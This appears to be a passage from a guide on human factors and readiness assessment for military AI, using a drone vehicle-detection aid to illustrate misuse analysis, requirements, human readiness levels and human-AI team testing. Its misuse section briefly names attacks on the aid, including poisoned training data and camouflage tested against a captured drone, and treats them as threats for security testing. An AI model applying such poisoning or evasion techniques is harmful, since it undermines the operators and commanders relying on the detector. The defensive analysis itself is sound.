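4. It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, the team works out why a reasonable person or a working machine might do this.

On the drone project, the shift supervisor's decision to assign aircraft is a control action. It becomes dangerous if two operators are ill and the supervisor gives six aircraft to a third operator. The supervisor might do so because the display shows how many aircraft are flying but not how many flags are waiting. The design change is to show the supervisor the queue of flags and to require a more senior officer's approval to assign an operator a fifth aircraft. An analysis of the operator's steps would probably miss this hazard, because the operator does nothing wrong.

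The overloaded operator is also a case of foreseeable misuse. Another operator may turn down the aid's sensitivity to stop the tone. A commander may take a quiet screen as proof that a road is empty, or send the drones over snow, where nobody has tested the aid. These people all mean well and are responding to real pressures. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society defines "use" to include misuse that a developer can reasonably foresee, so a warning in the manual is a weak answer under its standard. The best way to find such cases is to ask current operators which shortcuts they take and what their commanders praise them for. Remedies then go through the same process as those for errors. For instance, the system could log every change of sensitivity and display the terrain on which the army has tested it.

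### Malicious use and capture

An enemy might park dummy vehicles along a road to set off flags. One extra flag a minute would raise the operator's work from 40 to 60 seconds a minute, leaving no time to clear the queue. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone could test camouflage on the aid until it stops drawing boxes. Someone with access to the training data could train the aid to ignore a certain kind of truck. A properly trained operator could also misuse the cameras to follow a former partner.

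SHERPA is a poor tool for these cases. It deals with errors that happen by accident, some more often than others, so experience with similar equipment is a fair guide to their likelihood. An attacker looks for the worst case on purpose and changes method when a defence works. The analysts therefore need to be security engineers, intelligence staff who know the enemy's equipment, and testers who try to defeat the system. Their evidence includes the results of staged attacks, the history of the training data, and an examination of what a captured aircraft would reveal. A trial with honest operators provides none of this, and a security test cannot show whether a tired operator notices a vehicle that the aid has missed. (Commercial developers have a further kind of evidence, from trials of whether a model helps malicious users.)

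JSP 936 requires the hazard analysis to cover security as well as safety, and the security analysis to include poisoned data and inputs designed to mislead the AI. Different people do the two analyses, but they should share one register. For example, the dummy vehicles succeed because an operator needs 20 seconds for each flag, and only the human factors team knows that figure.

### Requirements that a trial can fail

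Findings do not bind a supplier until they are written as requirements. The NATO group behind the six dimensions drafted example requirements, including one that a system provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and act. Each project is meant to replace the bracketed words with a measurable value. If a project only removes the brackets, the requirement has no measurable limit that a supplier could fail to meet.

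| Bad requirement | Good requirement |
|---|---|
| The system shall give the operator sufficient time to review flags. | In a four-hour simulated night shift with four aircraft and two flags a minute, operators who have completed the two-week course shall correctly accept or reject at least 90% of flags within 30 seconds of the tone. |
| The system shall keep the operator engaged. | In the same trial, operators shall report at least half of the vehicles that the aid fails to flag. |

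The second good requirement guards against over-reliance. Without it, a supplier could train operators to look only at the boxes and still pass. Both requirements still need the other details specified in JSP 912, such as an owner and an objective level.

Some system requirements implicitly include human performance. Suppose the army asks for a system that reports 90% of the vehicles in view, and operators rely on an aid's flags to find them. If the aid flags 95% of the vehicles and operators accept 95% of those flags, the result is about 90%. If busy operators accept only 85%, it falls to 81%, even though the aid performs as specified. JSP 912 tells teams to split such a requirement so that human performance has its own target. The people running the gate can then see which part fell short and who has to fix it.

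The team also has to justify the numbers. One reasonable source is the performance of the system being replaced. JSP 936 allows a project to argue that an AI system carries no more risk than the people who did the work before. If drone operators with one aircraft each now report 85% of vehicles, a result of 81% with the new system would be worse, whatever the savings. The army can make this comparison only if someone measures the current operators before they move to new jobs.

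### How sound the cost figures are

The usual argument for doing all this early is that it saves money. The draft standard from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society supports this with two figures that don't hold up well. Citing works from 1992 and 1996, it states that projects commit about 70% of lifecycle costs by the detailed design phase and that changes cost up to 60 to 100 times more once the design is final.

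The second number comes from Roger Pressman's textbook on software engineering. *Rubric*, a page of notes on the claim, quotes the passage. An error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. The draft standard applies the top figure, which is for errors corrected after release, to the end of design, where Pressman's ratio would be 6.5 at most.

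Pressman's source was a set of IBM course notes from 1981, credited to a "Systems Sciences Institute". According to the notes in *Rubric*, there is scant evidence that this institute existed. The programmer Hillel Wayne reports in his newsletter, Computer Things, that Laurent Bossavit searched exhaustively for the study behind the figures, and Wayne concludes that it does not exist. Nobody can therefore check how the ratios were measured, or on what projects.

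In Berry's table of other published estimates, fixing a requirements error found only in testing costs from about 7 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it immediately. NASA alone, using three methods in 2010, got ratios of 21, 61 to 78, and 157 to 186.

The largest direct test, *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016), examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort than early ones. All the projects used the same development method, so the result may not hold for less disciplined teams. Two of the researchers also work for an organisation that promotes that method. The paper also lists studies that point the other way. Participants from Toshiba and IBM reported late-to-early ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, without publishing their data. At a NASA centre, by contrast,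 some non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early and 1.5 hours late. The size and type of project seem to matter a great deal, and all of this evidence concerns software.

The 70% figure is just as uncertain. Cluett, in the 1988 abstract *Life cycle costing-design to cost concepts*, places it at the concept phase, with another 20% settled during design and construction. By his account, projects have already committed more than 70% at the point where the draft standard applies the figure. The similar claim that design determines 70% to 90% of manufacturing cost is also poorly sourced. Ulrich and Pearson (1993), in *Does Product Design Really Determine 80% of Manufacturing Cost?*, traced one version to a study at Ford, which an employee told them was "just an informal survey". They then took apart 18 coffee makers, modelled what each would cost to make, and found that differences in design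 changed the cost slightly less than differences in how a factory might be run. *Design determines 70% of cost*, a later paper in the *Journal of Engineering Design*, also disputes the claim.

Even if the 70% figure is correct, it doesn't show how much of that cost early work could reduce. Ulrich and Pearson give the example of an electrical component that must contain gold. The gold may account for most of the component's cost, but the designer can do little about it. Similarly, an army that chooses to fly drones has to buy fuel, and early human factors work won't reduce that bill.

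A project can make a better case with its own numbers. Suppose the army flies 12 drones at a time. It needs three operators per shift if each handles four aircraft, and four if each handles three. If the queue calculation and a few days of timing show before design that four aircraft are too many, the army only has to change its plan. If it finds out after delivery, it has to recruit and train a third more operators, buy another workstation for each shift, or accept missed vehicles. A confusing label in the software might cost little to fix before or after delivery. The case for starting early is therefore strongest for staffing, physical layout and the division of work, and weakest for details that an update can change.

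### Signs that the work exists only on paper

A team can produce every document described here without learning anything about its users. Someone judging the first gate can look for these signs:

- Nobody on the team has watched the present equipment in use, and the task analysis matches the manual step for step, with no times in it.
- The list of users stops at the operator.
- The register has not changed since the workshop, or somebody closed a batch of entries on one day without attaching evidence.
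- "Training" is the remedy for nearly every error.
- The function allocation carries a later date than the choice of supplier, so it describes a product that somebody had already picked.
- The misuse analysis covers hackers and says nothing about tired staff, or the reverse.
- Requirements contain words such as "sufficient", "intuitive" or "user-friendly" where a number should be.

For a quicker check, the reviewer can trace each of three serious entries in the register to a requirement and a planned trial, then ask the team what it changed because of the analysis. On the drone project, a good answer would be that the team cut the planned number of aircraft per operator from six to four after timing the task. If the team cannot name a change, it probably wrote the analysis to fit a design it had already chosen.

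## Scoring how ready a system is for its users

The officials who decide whether a project advances rarely have time to read its whole human factors file. They usually see a single number for the technology, its technology readiness level (TRL). The human readiness level (HRL) scale adds a second number, also from 1 to 9, for how ready the technology is for the people who will use it. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) published the scale in 2021 as an American national standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021.

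### Nine levels in three phases

Up to level 3, a team works on paper and in the laboratory. At levels 4 to 6, it demonstrates the technology in increasingly realistic conditions, and from level 7 it tests, produces and fields the finished system. The table summarizes the expectations for each level in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's 2021 public draft.

| Phase | Level | What the team must have done |
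|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | Identified the likely users, the human abilities and limits that matter, and the main risks |
| | 2 | Described the users' basic tasks, studied errors on comparable systems, set design guidelines and begun choosing measures of performance |
| | 3 | Analysed tasks and needs using a rough proof of concept, and put human requirements into the system requirements |
| Demonstration | 4 | Compared design options using models, mock-ups and tests of parts of the job |
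| | 5 | Tested a better prototype on realistic parts of the job, with people from outside the design team who resemble the real users |
| | 6 | Measured representative users' performance with a working prototype, in a high-fidelity simulation or the real setting, including emergencies |
| Production and use | 7 | Tested the final development version in its operational environment and confirmed that earlier fixes work |
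| | 8 | Tested the production version with representative users, and settled the remaining problems before full production |
| | 9 | Put the system into service with its intended users, with specialists monitoring errors, accidents and training |

Before level 5, a team may test its ideas on students, colleagues or retired operators. Under an amendment proposed by HFES (2023), these "samples of convenience" are no longer acceptable by level 5. A retired pilot who tries the drone aid on a quiet afternoon may sort the flags quickly, but that is little evidence of how a young operator would perform at the end of a night shift.

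At level 6, the emphasis shifts from users' opinions of the system to objective measures of their performance, such as accuracy, completion times and errors, though opinions still count. An operator may like the drone aid and still miss most of the vehicles it fails to flag. Level 6 is also the last good chance to discover such problems, because the draft treats the human side of the design as essentially finished afterwards.

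### From questions to a rating

Each level has a list of yes/no questions. One question at level 2 is whether the team has identified potential sources of human error and misuse. The 2020 version of the scale had 74 questions in all, compared with 125 in a US Department of Energy calculator for technology readiness, according to *Understanding Human Readiness Levels* by Salazar, See and colleagues.

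The system's rating is the last level at which the answer to every question is yes. If the drone team has run an excellent simulator trial but never analysed the technicians' work, the system fails level 3 and stays at level 2. A team therefore cannot make up for skipped groundwork with an impressive demonstration.

Qualified human factors specialists answer the questions, cite evidence such as task analyses and test reports, and give reasons for the rating. They determine this rating separately from the technology rating, and managers then see the two together. The standard does not specify how to produce the evidence. Handley (2025) notes in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that the standard relies on each organisation's existing process. Two projects can therefore claim the same level after very different trials, as with the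 UK's system readiness levels.

The specialists may also tailor the list by deciding which questions need a "yes". This is sensible for a product with no living quarters, for example, but it also lets an assessor drop a question that would hold the rating down. Someone judging a gate should ask which questions the assessor dropped and whether the team already knew the answers at that point.

The US Army applied the method to its Precision Fires software, which lets soldiers on foot send and receive artillery messages on a handheld device. The handheld version had reached level 9 when the Army decided to extend the software to soldiers in vehicles. *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design*, by Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield, reports that the human factors team started again at level 1 for the vehicle version because the hardware, the users' roles and their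 tasks were different. The team reused earlier work that still applied, including the safety work, and had reached level 5 when the paper was written.

Some of the most useful findings came from watching soldiers work. In an exercise with the earlier version, soldiers could not set up the routing lists they needed for messages. Neither their training nor the team's description of how soldiers would use the system had covered this. The team corrected the description and applied the lesson to the vehicle version.

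### Comparing the two ratings

Ideally, the human and technical ratings rise together. If the human rating lags, the draft standard assigns a risk level based on the size of the gap and how far the technology has advanced. Up to TRL 5, a lag of one level is a medium risk, two levels a high risk, and three or more a very high risk. From TRL 6, the draft's text rates a lag of one level as high risk and any larger lag as very high.

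Suppose the drone aid is at TRL 5 and HRL 4. Its main components work in realistic terrain, but only colleagues of the designers have tried the screens. The risk is medium, because the team can still run a trial with real operators and change the design. At TRL 7 and HRL 6, the lag is still one level, but the risk is high because the aid now works on aircraft in an exercise, while its operators have shown only in a simulator that they can use it. At TRL 7 and HRL 4, the risk is very high, because the aid is nearly ready for production and no representative operator has ever used it.

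The penalty rises because engineers essentially freeze the design at TRL 7. As in British projects, a failed trial after that point is more likely to lead to extra training than to a redesign. The stricter rule starts at TRL 6 so that the project can prepare for the freeze.

The draft's chart does not quite match its text:

| Technology level | Human level | Risk in the text | Risk in the chart |
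|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | 5 | High | Medium |
| 6 | 4 | Very high | High |
| 7 | 6 | High | High |
| 7 | 5 | Very high | High |
| 7 | 4 | Very high | Very high |

The disagreement concerns the stage just before the freeze, when a warning is most useful. A project should take its matrix from the published edition, which HFES offers as a free download, and state in its plan which rule it follows. If doubt remains, the stricter reading is safer because an unnecessary user trial costs much less than a redesign after TRL 7.

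The human rating can also be higher than the technology rating. A software team can test a clickable mock-up with users before writing any of the real code, and the draft allows a gap of one or two levels early on. But no system can reach HRL 7 before TRL 7, because the test for HRL 7 requires the real hardware and software.

The draft gives reasons for its risk levels but no project data. Subtracting one rating from the other also treats all the steps as equal, although the draft calls level 6 a major step up. The matrix works best as a prompt to ask what is missing and how long it would take to catch up.

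### Adoption in the United States

Congress addressed the scale in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2025, the annual law on US defence policy. According to HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025), the act requires the Department of Defense to review the standard for possible use in its procedures and to report the human readiness level of every major development and acquisition programme. HFES had lobbied for this for several years. Sandia National Laboratories' press release *Setting standards* mentions only the review. The reporting duty would matter far more, so the wording of the act is worth checking before relying on it.

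The US Department of Defense adopted the Human Readiness Levels standard on 1 August 2025. *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), the announcement from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, says that progress on the human readiness scale should mirror progress on the technology readiness scale. However, it sets no minimum level for any decision point and does not give anyone the authority to stop a programme whose human readiness rating lags.

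Published ratings come mainly from the Army's artillery software. Pamela Savage-Knepshield, who led the human factors work on Precision Fires and now works for the contractor CACI, has applied the scale to four such programmes, according to Sandia National Laboratories. She describes it as a "security net" for soldiers. Her judgement comes from experience with the scale, but there is no comparison with similar programmes that did not use it.

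Congress also told the Federal Aviation Administration to review the standard, and Sandia reports that the agency is finalising how to use it. The standard is due for its five-yearly review in 2026, and Judi See, who chaired the committee that wrote it, has been collecting suggestions from users. Because the review may change the standard, a contract that cites it should name the edition.

### Applying the scale to machine learning

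A machine-learning model can become more accurate and harder to work with at the same time. To catch this, Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, require a system to meet two exit criteria at each human readiness level before it advances. The technical criterion covers the data or the model, and the one they call social covers the people who work with the model or are affected by it.

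The example is a model that helps decide which repairs come first. Engineers, technicians and managers have many failure records, and they rank the same jobs differently because their knowledge and experience differ. The model is meant to make the ranking more consistent and reduce the work. The table shows five of the nine levels.

| Level | Technical criterion | Social criterion |
|---|---|---|
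| 1 | Identify the maintenance records and failure descriptions that the model needs | Study the staff's tasks and roles, and the limits on how well they interpret records |
| 3 | Choose candidate models and plan experiments to compare them | Decide how staff will learn that a job is urgent |
| 5 | Check the model's output against experts' judgements on a sample of records | Have staff rank jobs with a realistic prototype |
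| 7 | Measure accuracy, false alarms and missed faults on live work orders | Have staff use the system live, in routine work and in emergencies |
| 9 | Monitor performance and check for bias in the ranking | Review privacy, fairness and openness |

The pairing makes it harder for a team to advance a system on good accuracy figures alone. But the example describes what a team should do and reports no trial results. The technical criterion at level 5 is also a weak test of the model. It relies on agreement with experts, but the project began because experts disagreed about the ranking. The team would need a better benchmark, such as which faults later caused a breakdown.

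The social criteria are harder to apply consistently. Yalim and Handley admit that terms such as "appropriate interpretability" have no standard measure, so two assessors could reach different answers from the same evidence. They also warn that the double set of checks may cost too much for small organisations. They add that the method may need to be fundamentally rethought for generative AI, because its output varies unpredictably. A team testing a chatbot cannot list the possible outputs in advance and check whether users understand each one.

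"AI readiness" can also mean how prepared institutions are to adopt AI, as in the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. An institution could score well on that index and still buy a system that its staff cannot use safely.

### How well the scale has been tested

A good rating scale should be reliable, meaning that different assessors give the same system the same rating, and valid, meaning that systems with higher ratings tend to have fewer problems in use. Public evidence on both is limited, and most of it comes from the people who developed the scale.

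Salazar and colleagues describe a small reliability test in which members of the scale's working group read an account of a past project with a known human factors problem. Each member independently picked the first question on the scale that would have exposed the problem, and the organisers compared the answers with an expert's choice. The paper explains the method but gives no scores. The participants were specialists, and matching a question to a known problem is easier than rating a whole system whose problems nobody has found yet.

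The test used an agreement index that runs from 0 to 1. In its usual form, the index is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the assessors' answers to the variance expected from random choice. For example, if five assessors rate a system at levels 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, the variance of their answers is 0.8. Random choice among nine levels would give a variance of about 6.7, so the index is about 0.88. The index is this high even though the highest and lowest ratings are two levels apart, which is enough to turn a low risk into a high one in the matrix. A project should therefore ask for both the index and how often assessors differ by one level or more.

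The evidence for the scale's validity is mostly retrospective. Members of the working group chose past projects they knew firsthand and looked for the earliest question that would have revealed each project's problems. In a guided example, the expert found that question at level 1. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes an Army technology that was not ready for its users. The task analyses were incomplete, key functions were hard to use, and nobody had written a requirement that soldiers be able to carry it. Questions at the early levels of the scale cover such gaps.

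These exercises show that the questions cover real kinds of failure, but not that an assessor without hindsight would have answered "no". The exercises also included no successful projects, so they cannot show how often the scale would raise a false alarm.

The developers' comparison with JSP 912 and the US nuclear review model suggests that the scale covers the right topics, but a scale can do that and still produce ratings that predict nothing. In a separate study at Sandia, See and her colleagues interviewed 26 designers and developers, who thought the scale would be useful and wanted it built into the tools they already had. Their answers suggest that engineers would accept the scale, but are weak evidence that it is accurate.

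A fair test would be to record ratings before systems enter service and then compare the errors, accidents and training costs of systems with high and low ratings. If the Department of Defense does collect ratings for all its major programmes, it could run this test within a few years. The test would have to account for good management, which probably improves ratings and also reduces problems in other ways.

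### What one number leaves out

The drone aid has several groups of users. Suppose that, taken separately, its operators would justify level 6, the headquarters staff level 5 and the technicians level 3. Under the strict rule, the system is at level 3, because the questions should cover everyone who operates, supports or uses the output of the system. But an assessor who thinks mainly of operators will write 6, and readers won't be able to detect the mistake from the score alone. A single score can also hide differences within a group, for example if experienced operators do well and new ones do badly.

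An earlier framework, which Michael O'Neil developed for the US Coast Guard in a 2014 thesis, avoided part of this problem. As See describes it in her slides, it gives each human factors domain, such as training or staffing, one score for its effect on the system's performance and another for whether work in that domain is behind, level with or ahead of the project. Managers have more to read, but they can see which domains are weak. A project can do the same with the HRL scale by rating each group of users separately and reporting the lowest rating beside the full list.

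A rating also describes the design that users tried. In the Army project, it was obvious that soldiers in vehicles needed a fresh assessment. A retrained model can look exactly the same on the screen. Suppose engineers improve the drone aid so that it finds more vehicles, and four aircraft now produce three flags a minute instead of two. The operator can no longer keep up, just as with six aircraft under the old model. The technology has improved, but the level 6 that operators earned with the old model no longer holds. Yalim and Handley recommend repeating the assessment after every significant update, though they concede that deciding what counts as significant is subjective. (Software that changes every few weeks makes this a question for the decision to advance.)

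The scale's most serious weakness as a gate is that a team can earn a level by doing the work, whatever the result. According to the draft standard, the scale measures how far the team has completed its human factors "activities and processes". The Army project's target was for 85% of soldiers to manage each task at the first attempt. The latest test of the vehicle version found 13 issues that missed this target, but the software was still rated at level 5. This is defensible, because trials at that level exist to find faults while engineers can still fix them. However, an official who sees only "HRL 5" would not learn about the 13 issues.

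The team also judged those issues by whether at least 85% of soldiers rated a task as easy. A soldier may find a task easy but fail to complete it correctly, so the project still needs the objective measurements that level 6 calls for.

Results should count for more at the higher levels, but the standard allows some flexibility even there. If a key requirement is still unmet at level 8, under the draft the specialists are to work out a "mutually agreeable path forward" with the engineers. The level's name has also changed, from validating "total human-system performance" in the draft to verifying the "human systems design" in the later wording given by Handley and colleagues. The new name is weaker, because verification usually means checking a product against its specification, while validation means checking that it does the job its users need.

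Printing the results next to the rating would fix this. For the drone aid, the line on the decision paper might read: "HRL 6. Flags handled correctly within 30 seconds: 93% (required: 90%). Unflagged vehicles reported: 41% (required: 50%)." The rating alone suggests that the aid is ready for the next stage, but the 41% shows that operators rely on it too much.

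## Testing with the people who will use it

The 41% figure in the drone aid's decision paper could only have come from a trial with operators. Engineers can run the aid on recorded video to find out which vehicles it misses, but they can't learn from this whether a person relying on the aid will notice those vehicles. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) point out in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has focused on the technical product and not on its integration with operators, even though that integration may affect performance.

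American defence guidance separates developmental testing, which checks during design that a system meets its specification, from operational testing, in which representative personnel use the system in its planned environment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains the distinction for the US Air Force. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In May 2025, Secretary Hegseth cut the office that issued the manual by about half, so a project should find out early who will run its test.

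The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is the most useful document for developmental testing. It summarises 2024 guidance from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which lists 13 human factors topics for testers to examine. These topics include whether users can predict what the system will do, whether they know its limits, and whether their training worked.

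### Why testing the parts is not enough

In Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, an AI system that is right 95% of the time can do worse in practice than one that is right 90% of the time, if people struggle to put its errors right. The arithmetic is simple. Let *a* be the share of the machine's answers that are correct, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the user corrects, and *o* the share of its correct answers that the user wrongly overrules. The pair is then right this often:

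a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c

Suppose users of the 95% system correct 20% of its errors and overrule 2% of its correct answers. Users and system together are then right 94.1% of the time, slightly less often than the system alone. If users of the 90% system correct 70% of its errors and overrule 1% of its correct answers, together they are right 96.1% of the time.

The formula also shows why it is hard for a user to improve on an accurate machine. A system that is right 95% of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a user who overrules 1% of the right answers has to correct 19% of the wrong ones to break even. Helmer and colleagues observe that many military systems depend on a person to fix the machine's errors, but that testers generally don't check whether people do so and often ignore the chance that a person will overrule a correct choice.

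Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 studies and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The gap was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Combining the two helped when people were better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better.

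Most of those systems predated generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analyze a newer set of 420 papers on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* and report that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 70% of unassisted people. But people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of the evidence cannot show whether the person improved on what the AI would have done alone.

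AI agents selected these papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Results varied so much between experiments that the average can't predict how a particular product will do. Pairs did better when they divided the work, but the researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments, not a proven cause.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) reports a British experiment in which 1,298 people read medical scenarios and said what the condition might be and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever source they liked. Working alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Some users left out important symptoms, and others received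 good and bad suggestions together and chose a bad one. The chatbots are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. Tests with simulated patients, which cost much less than tests with people, did not predict the users' poor results. This fits the view of Helmer and colleagues that nobody yet has a validated way to simulate the people in a human-AI team.

Combining people with AI can also work well. In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI system scored the mammograms of about half of 106,000 women. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, while two radiologists read every image in the comparison group. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that the AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings. The AI was used mainly to allocate the radiologists' time. The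 trial had no group that relied on AI alone, but it showed whether the new arrangement was better than the old one, which was what the health service needed to know.

### Choosing the setting, the people and the conditions

A part-task trial tests one step of the job, such as judging recorded flags on a laptop. A high-fidelity simulation reproduces the whole job, and a field exercise uses the real equipment outdoors. Most projects need all three, roughly from least to most expensive.

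| Setting | What it is good for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Part-task trial | Many repetitions, and comparing two displays | Fatigue, competing work and teamwork |
| High-fidelity simulation | Emergencies and planted faults, the same for every crew | Anything its designers forgot to include |
| Field exercise | Bad weather, radio trouble and the shortcuts people take | Rare events, and often the true number of vehicles in view |

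The CDAO wants testers to judge training on representative users, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. For the drone aid, that means operators drawn at random from the units that will receive it, including new operators and some coming off a night shift. People who don't operate the system may need separate tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that human-machine teaming is harder to test when a system will meet untrained people who know nothing about it, and lists danger to bystanders among the risks.

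The trial should cover normal work, degraded conditions and emergencies. In normal work, everything functions and flags arrive at the expected rate. Degraded conditions might include haze that doubles the false flags, a delayed video link, or a shift that is one operator short. An emergency might be one aircraft losing power while the other three keep producing flags. The most revealing degraded condition is often a silent failure, in which the aid stops flagging one aircraft's video and gives no warning.

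Testers can't try every situation an autonomous system might face, because weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action can easily combine into billions of them, and a project may get tens of participants at best. Interpolating between a few test points is also risky, because a machine-learning model may respond very differently to two nearly identical images. No theory predicts where a model's performance will drop, whereas engineers know that conversation over a voice link deteriorates sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to search for the worst case by using each failure to choose the next test.

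A sensible plan is to run this search on the machine alone, where thousands of attempts are practical, and then show people the failures it finds, mixed with ordinary correct outputs. The CDAO also recommends free play, in which crews use the system however they like and testers follow up on anything unexpected. This can reveal behavior that a script would not include, such as an operator turning down the sensitivity to stop the tone.

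### Comparing four ways of doing the job

The drone trial should compare the operator using the aid, the operator working without it, the aid alone and the present system. In a hypothetical result, the aid raises 480 flags in a four-hour shift, and a fifth of them are wrong.

| Arrangement for four aircraft | Vehicles reported | False reports per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Present system, with one operator per aircraft | 85% | 6 |
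| One operator without the aid | 50% | 4 |
| The aid alone, with every flag sent to headquarters | 95% | 96 |
| One operator with the aid | 92% | 14 |

The aid would have looked very successful if the trial had only compared one operator working with and without it. The full table shows a trade-off. The operator loses a few of the vehicles that the aid finds but stops most of the false reports. Compared with the present system, the army finds more vehicles with three fewer operators, but headquarters gets more than twice as many false reports, some of them about the farmer's tractor. The results can't settle whether that is acceptable, but they identify it as the question the people at the gate should debate.

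Every operator should work under each arrangement that includes an operator, in varying order and with different recordings of similar difficulty. Differences between people then largely cancel out, and practice doesn't favour whichever arrangement comes last.

The unaided comparison gets harder to run once people are used to AI. In 2026 the research group METR reported that many software developers in its follow-up experiments avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. Those tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so leaving them out would make the tools look less useful than they are. This is another reason to measure how current operators perform before the new system arrives.

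### What to measure

Task outcome is the obvious measure, and the requirements usually specify it, but people can get the right result for a bad reason. For example, an operator who rejects every flag left in the queue at the end of a shift will correctly reject some false ones. The Department of Defense argues that with so few test cases, a good outcome doesn't show that the next one will be good too, so testers also need to find out whether the decision had valid grounds.

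Observers record each slip, mistake and near miss, including those the operator corrected, and ask the operator about it afterwards. The type of error matters because the same wrong button press could be a slip, which calls for moving the button, or a misunderstanding of what the button does, which calls for a new label. But observers have to infer what the operator intended, and the operator may not remember or may invent a sensible reason. Two observers should therefore classify the errors independently and use video of the test to settle disagreements.

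The standard questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100, with high scores meaning a heavier load or worse performance. In the original version, they also compare the scales in pairs to give each a weight. Many testers skip the weighting and average the six ratings.

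An operator who answers 80, 10, 85, 40, 70 and 45 on the six workload scales has a moderate average of 55, even though the 85 for time pressure suggests that the operator could barely keep up. There is no agreed score above which work becomes unsafe. People also rate a session from memory, so their ratings of a mostly quiet hour may not reflect a brief overload during an emergency. A low score doesn't necessarily mean good performance, because people can do badly at undemanding work such as watching a reliable machine. Testers should report all six scales, ask about the busiest few minutes separately, and compare the answers with the performance data.

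People can be badly wrong about how much a tool helps them. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR thinks newer tools probably do save time, but better tools don't make self-reports more accurate.

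**Situation awareness** means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Testers using Mica Endsley's method, SAGAT, freeze the simulation at unexpected moments, blank the screens and ask operators questions such as "Which aircraft has the least fuel?" and "Which will lose sight of the road first?" They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. Freezing interrupts the work, tests memory as well as awareness, and is impossible with real aircraft in flight. Testers can instead ask questions while the work continues, but that adds to the operators' workload. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easy, but the ratings are unreliable because operators can't report what they failed to notice. The CDAO tells testers to go beyond self-reports, but not to promise additional measures in the test plan without the resources to carry them out.

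Eye tracking can show whether the operator looked at an aircraft's video, but not whether the operator took anything in. When the operator and the aid share the job of watching an area, testers should also record every period when any part of it was unwatched.

A test of trust calibration needs to show whether people accept a system's correct advice and reject its wrong advice, not only how much they say they trust it. The CDAO considers trust well calibrated when people's reliance on the system matches its performance. In a hypothetical test with 200 flags, 160 of them correct, an operator would ideally accept those 160 and reject the other 40.

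| Operator | Correct flags accepted | Wrong flags rejected | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 158 of 160 | 22 of 40 | 90% |
| B | 146 of 160 | 34 of 40 | 90% |

Operators A and B both meet a requirement to handle 90% of flags correctly. A accepts 18 false reports and rejects two real vehicles, so A relies on the aid too much. B accepts six false reports and rejects 14 real vehicles, so B may rely on it too little. An operator who accepted every flag would score 80%, so an overall score of 82% would mean very little. Testers should therefore report separate error rates for false reports and real vehicles, and a third rate for vehicles the aid didn't flag. They should also break the rates down by condition, because an operator who accepts 95% of flags in both daylight and fog has not noticed that the aid is worse in fog.

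Even these rates don't show whether the advice changed the operator's mind. One remedy is to ask operators for a judgement before and after they see the advice, but this makes them think harder than they would at work, so the trial may underestimate over-reliance. Another remedy is to show similar images to some operators with the aid and to others without it. This doesn't change how they behave, but it needs more people.

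The methods are still incomplete. The CDAO knows of no ready-made measure for the effect of the system's explanations or for emergent behaviour, and the Department of Defense says its measures of human-machine teams are not yet comprehensive or mature. Any claim in a test plan to have solved these measurement problems therefore warrants some scepticism.

### How many people to test

Medical device makers usually test 15 people from each user group. If 10% of users would make a certain error, and participants make it independently of one another, the chance that none of the 15 makes it is 0.9^15, or about 21%. The trial therefore has about a 79% chance of showing the error at least once. If only 1% of users would make the error, the chance of seeing it falls to 14%.

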